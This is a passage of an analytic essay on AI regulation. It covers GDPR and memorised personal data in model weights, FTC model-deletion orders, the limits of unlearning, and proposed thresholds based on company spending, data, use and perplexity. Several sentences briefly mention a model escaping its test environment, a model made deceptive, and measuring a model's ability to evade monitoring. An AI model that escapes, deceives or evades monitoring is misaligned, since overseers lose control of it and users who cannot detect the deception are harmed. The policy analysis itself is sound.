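The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable person. Authorities decide whether someone is identifiable by considering the means people are reasonably likely to use. A passage that no one could realistically extract may therefore fall outside the regulation, even if researchers can prove that the model memorised it.

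Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Its main reason was that a model processes text as tokens, often fragments of words, and learns general relationships between them. A fragment such as "Mia" or "ler" does not identify anyone. The authority also argued that extracting personal data by attacking a model usually takes disproportionate effort.

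Under the view that a model's parameters contain no personal data, people could not demand that a company delete or correct their data in the model, although they could object to what a chatbot writes about them. A business could also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, provided the business itself handled questions and answers lawfully.

The argument about tokens is weak. Individual letters in a telephone directory don't identify anyone either, but their order does, and the memorisation studies show that models can learn the exact order of thousands of tokens. The argument about effort is better, because EU law does consider effort. But the effort required depends on the model and the person, so this argument cannot support a conclusion about all language models.

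The European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national authorities, took a case-by-case approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they mean to.

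Developers who claim that a model is anonymous have to support the claim with evidence, such as how they selected and cleaned the training data and how well the model resisted attempts to extract that data. Under the opinion, a model also contains personal data if it is meant to reveal information about particular people or imitate them, for example by reproducing someone's voice.

The Board's test can give different results for the same parameter values, depending on who can use the model and how. Suppose a model has memorised a private person's address from a page that hundreds of websites copied. If only ten employees can use the model, through an interface that blocks addresses, the chance of extraction may be insignificant. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each address in a town and see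 whether one stands out, even if the model hasn't written it. Publishing weights can therefore bring a model under the regulation.

### Later decisions and a proposed new definition

France's data protection authority took a similar approach in guidance it completed in July 2025. It expects developers who trained a model on personal data to test whether anyone can extract the data, and to document the result. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The judges considered whether Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. That question arises whether or not the model's parameters contain the posts.

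In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about coded comments that a public body had sent to a consulting firm. It held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, and that for the recipient this depends on whether it can realistically identify the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the change, which they thought went well beyond the court's ruling.

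The principle works well for coded comments because only the sender has the key that connects codes with names. It fits model weights less well because a model may have memorised a name together with an address, and a company that downloads the weights can then extract both about as easily as the developer can. The proposed definition would help most with a model that had memorised details without names, such as a medical history from which only the hospital could recognise the patient.

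### Orders to delete models

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models without first deciding what the parameters contain. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that face recognition was off unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC made it delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

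The FTC ordered the models deleted to stop Everalbum from keeping something valuable that it had obtained by deceiving people, so it did not have to prove that the models could reproduce anyone's face. The commission had included algorithms in a 2019 deletion order against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, and it has used the remedy several times since the Everalbum case.

| Case | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete besides the data |
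|---|---|---|
| WW International, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms based on the data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in shops wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | Models and algorithms based on the images |
| Avast, 2024 | A security company sold customers' browsing histories after promising privacy | Products and algorithms that its subsidiary derived from them |

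None of these companies had to delete a general-purpose language model, which could cost tens of millions of dollars to replace. Deleting such a model would be disproportionate if the only problem were one person's address, but might be justified if the developer had stolen most of the training data. Opinion 28/2024 allows European authorities to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, but they must consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

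The remedy also depends on the company having the only copies, so it would not work for published weights. If a company distills an unlawful model by training a student model on its answers, and then deletes only the original, the student may retain much of what the company gained. An order against a language model developer would therefore also need to cover models trained on the original's outputs.

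### Why deleting the data does not change the model

A trained model no longer needs its training data, so deleting the data doesn't change its parameters. In the courier firm's model described at the beginning, the first delivery record moved the two parameters from 1 and 3 to 2 and 3.5. If the firm then shreds the record, the parameters stay at 2 and 3.5.

The firm also cannot remove the record's effect by simply reversing that step if it has trained the model further. Suppose the second record is a trip of 1 kilometre with 2 stops that took 12 minutes. The same training rule produces these values:

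| What the firm does | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on both records | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Trains on both, then reverses the first step | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Trains on the second record only | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Reversing the first step gives the wrong answer because the size of the second step depended on the first. If the firm had never used the first record, the model would have made a larger error on the second and changed more in response. Training a language model involves many thousands of such steps, each dependent on all the earlier ones.

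### What machine unlearning can do

Machine unlearning removes the effect of particular training data from a finished model. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), reduced the computation this takes by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. With ten parts, a deletion request requires retraining only one of the models. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which makes the method a poor fit for large language models, whose abilities depend on training one model on an enormous amount of text.

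Developers of language models therefore use approximate methods. One is to train the model further to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities. These methods can stop a model from reproducing a passage. But in *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight of them on removing news articles and the *Harry Potter* books, and found that they generally made the model worse at other tasks and worked poorly under repeated removal requests. Most also left signs that the model had been trained on the removed text.

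Removed text can also come back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the parameters in four bits, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed the values so little that rounding cancelled many of the changes. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.31 to 0.28, four-bit storage with a scale of 0.1 rounds both to 0.3. A developer could pass a regulator's test with the full-precision file and then publish a smaller version that contains most of the deleted knowledge.

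A regulator could check whether unlearning has worked by comparing the removed passages with similar ones that the model never saw. If the removed passages still score higher for memorisation, the unlearning has failed. If they do not, the model may still contain the text, since a different prompt or further training might bring it back. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test can establish memorisation but cannot rule it out.

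Whether approximate unlearning is good enough depends on which law applies. Under Opinion 28/2024, a developer has to make extraction very unlikely. For a closed model, unlearning, output filters and restricted access might together achieve this. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter alone would not be enough, because the lyrics would remain in the parameters. Neither unlearning nor a filter would comply with an FTC order to delete a model. For published weights, the developer has to prevent memorisation before release.

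## Proposals to regulate the company, the data, the use or the measured capability instead

Parameter counts are a poor guide to danger, and compute thresholds miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Several proposals would therefore base duties on the company, the data, the use or the measured capability. Compared with a size rule, each would add some developers or models and drop others.

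### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

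Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against using the model as the unit of regulation with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its gains came from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. They conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

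They also point out that many products combine several models with other software. A hundred small models working together may be more dangerous than one large model, even if each took little compute to train. Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from a model. It might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that oversees them.

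Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so much of the law applies to the bank as a whole. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and the software around them.

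They do not recommend particular duties. The lightest duty they describe is disclosing risky activities and newly discovered dangerous abilities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

One advantage of regulating the company is that the law does not have to define what counts as a new model. A rule that requires a report on each new model would have to specify whether Mistral made a second one when it kept training Large 4 after the preview. Under a rule that applies to the company, Mistral could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and report any major decision in between. The rule could also cover testing before release, where lawyers disagree about whether the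 EU AI Act applies.

Suppose a company trains 20 models with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations each. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million in hardware for $10^{26}$ operations, the runs would cost about $1.26 billion. The entity rule's spending trigger would therefore cover the company, while a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would cover none of its models. The entity rule would also cover a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells too little to meet the revenue triggers in state law.

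Conversely, if a laboratory spends $300 million a year, about half of it on one run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a compute threshold covers its model but the entity rule does not cover the laboratory. Cheaper hardware makes this more common. If the cost of computation halves, a company can do for $500 million what used to take $1 billion, so a fixed spending trigger covers fewer of the companies able to build a given model, while a fixed compute threshold covers more of them.

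Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that a leading AI developer would find it hard to hide. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the leaders. They admit they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because new dangers are likely to appear there first. This argument is persuasive, but it makes the entity rule another way to identify the leading companies, and compute already identifies them fairly well.

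### Regulating the data

Gupta and colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining a model with particular information, either in training or during use. In their extreme case, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about designing a chemical weapon. But with suitable data, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions from documents, although GPT-3.5 was normally much better.

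They distinguish retrieval from derivation. In retrieval, a model returns information, such as a credit card number, that it has memorised or found in a connected database. In derivation, it combines harmless pieces of information into something new. For example, a model given a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook might work out how to build a toy rocket, although neither book explains how.

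Proposals to regulate the data would require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data and document the contents and sources of the rest. A regulator could then use a standard ranking of risky information to estimate what the model could retrieve. Existing laws on classified documents, personal data and sexual images of children already restrict some of this material, so legislators might not need an entirely new system. Filtering also happens before the developer spends money on training, so a data rule would apply as early as any rule based on model size.

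Their proposal still uses parameter count. They suggest that a model needs a minimum size to be fluent (to produce well-formed answers), and that beyond this size better data improves correctness more than extra parameters do. They are developing a test that would plot fluency and correctness for each task. A developer whose model was too good at a dangerous task could then reduce its parameter count or remove part of its training data. The hypothesis is plausible, but a regulator could not use it until someone has measured these curves for the dangerous tasks.

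A rule based on training data would cover a 7-billion-parameter model trained on research into dangerous viruses, even though the model falls below a general compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on biological threats also support filtering dangerous material out of training data.

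Filtering works much less well against derivation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that derived information is harder to measure. Filtering also fits reinforcement learning badly. A model that trains on automatically generated tasks, as DeepSeek's do, may become good at hacking by practising ordinary programming, and an inspector might find nothing dangerous in a description of those tasks. A threshold that counts compute from reinforcement learning would at least show that the training took place.

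### Regulating the use

Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the data paper, later made a related argument about use. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a large Ford pickup truck driven slowly by experienced drivers with a small Fiat driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers. The smaller Fiat is more dangerous, and the same speed limit applies to both vehicles.

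They are mostly concerned with everyday failures, such as biased or inaccurate answers. A model trained on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa, because the patients, the diseases and the way doctors write are different. Further training may not fully correct this. The clinic can't learn anything about the problem from the model's parameter count.

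Frazier and Reddie suggest ratings like the age ratings on video games. An industry body, or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would rate how suitable a model is for particular uses. Developers would disclose four kinds of information:

- which subjects and settings the training data covers;
- where the data came from and how the developer selected it;
- how the model scores on standard measures of bias;
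- how old the data is, since a rating might expire sooner in a fast-changing field.

Such ratings could help a hospital choose a model of any size. They would do little to stop a criminal who downloads a model's weights, because the criminal does not need a good rating. They would also not cover a model that escapes from its developer's test environment before anyone has put it to use. Developers may also resist the disclosures, because the Munich judgment on song lyrics gives them good reason to fear that a detailed account of their training data will be used in a copyright claim.

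The car comparison is also incomplete. Governments set speed limits for drivers, but they also set safety standards for vehicles, because drivers cannot be expected to discover faulty brakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that if training has made an AI model deceptive, its users usually cannot detect this and may be the people it deceives.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on use can cost more than rules on developers, because they apply to so many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect someone's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. An algorithm on a social network determines who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed an assessment just to post one. They illustrate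 this with a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

HB 1709 was a broad bill, so its faults do not count against narrower rules. The EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent targets one harmful use and does not affect job advertisements. It also covers image models too small for any compute threshold to reach. Frazier and Reddie would keep compute as a reason to look more closely at a model's data and intended uses, so their proposal is less of a replacement for size rules than its title suggests.

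### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should approach AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, describes four kinds of threshold that a legislature could use and gives a precedent for each from another area of law.

| What the threshold measures | Possible measure for AI | Precedent |
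|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most 10 workers do not have to keep certain injury records |
| Cost | Training compute | Factories need a permit if they could emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of business users | The EU places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users |

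The experts advise legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. If they want to spare start-ups, they can exempt small companies. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should use tests of that ability. If they are worried about disruption to society, they should look at how many people depend on the model.

A legislator then has to consider when the developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone else can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide that a rule does not apply to them. Researchers found widespread silence from employers after New York City began regulating hiring software, because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them. Outsiders can repeat a test on a model but may have no way to observe how much data went into it, which is a difficulty for Gupta and colleagues'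 proposal.

Bommasani and colleagues caution against using general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have few employees compared with older corporations. A rule based on size could also cover a large supermarket chain that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exclude the supermarket chain because it counts only spending on advanced AI, but it would also miss a company that built a strong model cheaply.

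The experts think training compute should not be the only threshold. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use it only as a first filter, if at all. Tests of risk and measures of impact fit the purpose of safety rules better, but people still disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. The experts also want regulators to be able to adjust a measure's value or replace the measure.

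How a regulator combines the thresholds affects which models it finds. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute filter selects 30 for testing, including 7 of the dangerous ones. If only models that pass the compute filter are tested, the regulator will miss the other 3, however good the tests are. If it also tests the 50 most widely used of the remaining models, it might find 2 more, for a total of 9 out of 10 from 80 tests. A rule that covers models meeting any one of several conditions is therefore better than one that requires them to meet every condition, as Biden's order did.

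### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The newest proposal, made by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), would limit how far AI capabilities may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if the safeguards are demanding, but the proposal does not yet specify them.

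Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity as a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

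where the loss is the average negative natural logarithm used in scaling laws. Take a passage of three tokens to which a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures a model's loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematics model.

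Perplexity has an advantage over parameter count and compute because it falls when a developer trains more efficiently. By this measure, Chinchilla ranks above the larger but weaker Gopher. A perplexity limit could also cover a model that reached a very low loss with less than $10^{26}$ operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

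The main reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. Pretraining loss does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

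| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 would have been rated equal. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would count at least some of the training that perplexity does not reflect.

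Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on an index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though even that might allow useful extra time. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably, especially once a cap gives every developer a reason to concentrate on later training.

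### How a developer could game the measure

Anyone can raise a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be highly capable at everything else.

A less obvious trick would be to make the model put half of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. This halves the probability of each correct token and adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 1.45, worse than GPT-3.5. The company could then block the meaningless token in its product to give users the original model's full ability. An inspector with access to the model would notice this quickly. According to oaoage, Kaplan's concern includes subtler changes to the training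 process and the test format.

Even honest developers can get different perplexities for equally good predictions. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the log probability over characters instead of tokens, but the developers would also need to use the same test text.

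The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own private code, and that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. A published test would not solve this, because its text could end up in the training data and make the loss look lower. An independent body could instead keep a test text secret and run the test inside each company. Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies, and would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

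The limit is also hard to choose. Altman and Brockman want to restrict AI relative to people, but a loss of 0.76 does not indicate how a model compares with a person. OpenAI learned what such a model could do in mathematics only after training it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers would therefore have to set each new limit partly by guesswork or test the models directly, in which case the restriction would depend mostly on the tests.

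### What a developer can know before training

Defenders of size rules can answer many of these proposals by pointing out, as Heim and Koessler do, that a developer can calculate compute before training but cannot test a model until it exists. A developer that expects to cross a compute threshold can therefore prepare secure machines for the weights in advance. Measures of impact come even later, because nobody can count a model's users until after release. Bommasani and colleagues also stress these differences in timing. A regulator can hardly expect a developer to have managed its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies.

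Tests can also come too late if companies avoid running them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brings the company under the law. A compute threshold does not create this problem, because a developer must know how much compute it needs in order to plan and pay for training. Government testing would reduce the problem, but officials would still need a way to decide which models to test.

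The reply is weaker against the proposal to regulate companies, since a company also plans its spending in advance. It is only partly true of perplexity, because developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs, watch it fall during training and stop at an agreed point. They cannot forecast nearly as well how much reinforcement learning will add to the model's capability afterwards.

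The reply also gives little support for using parameter count. A developer usually sets the number of parameters when it chooses the architecture, so this is one of the first figures available. But the developer can estimate training compute, the better measure, as soon as it also decides how much text to use, which is still before training begins. A regulator would therefore lose almost no time by waiting for that estimate.
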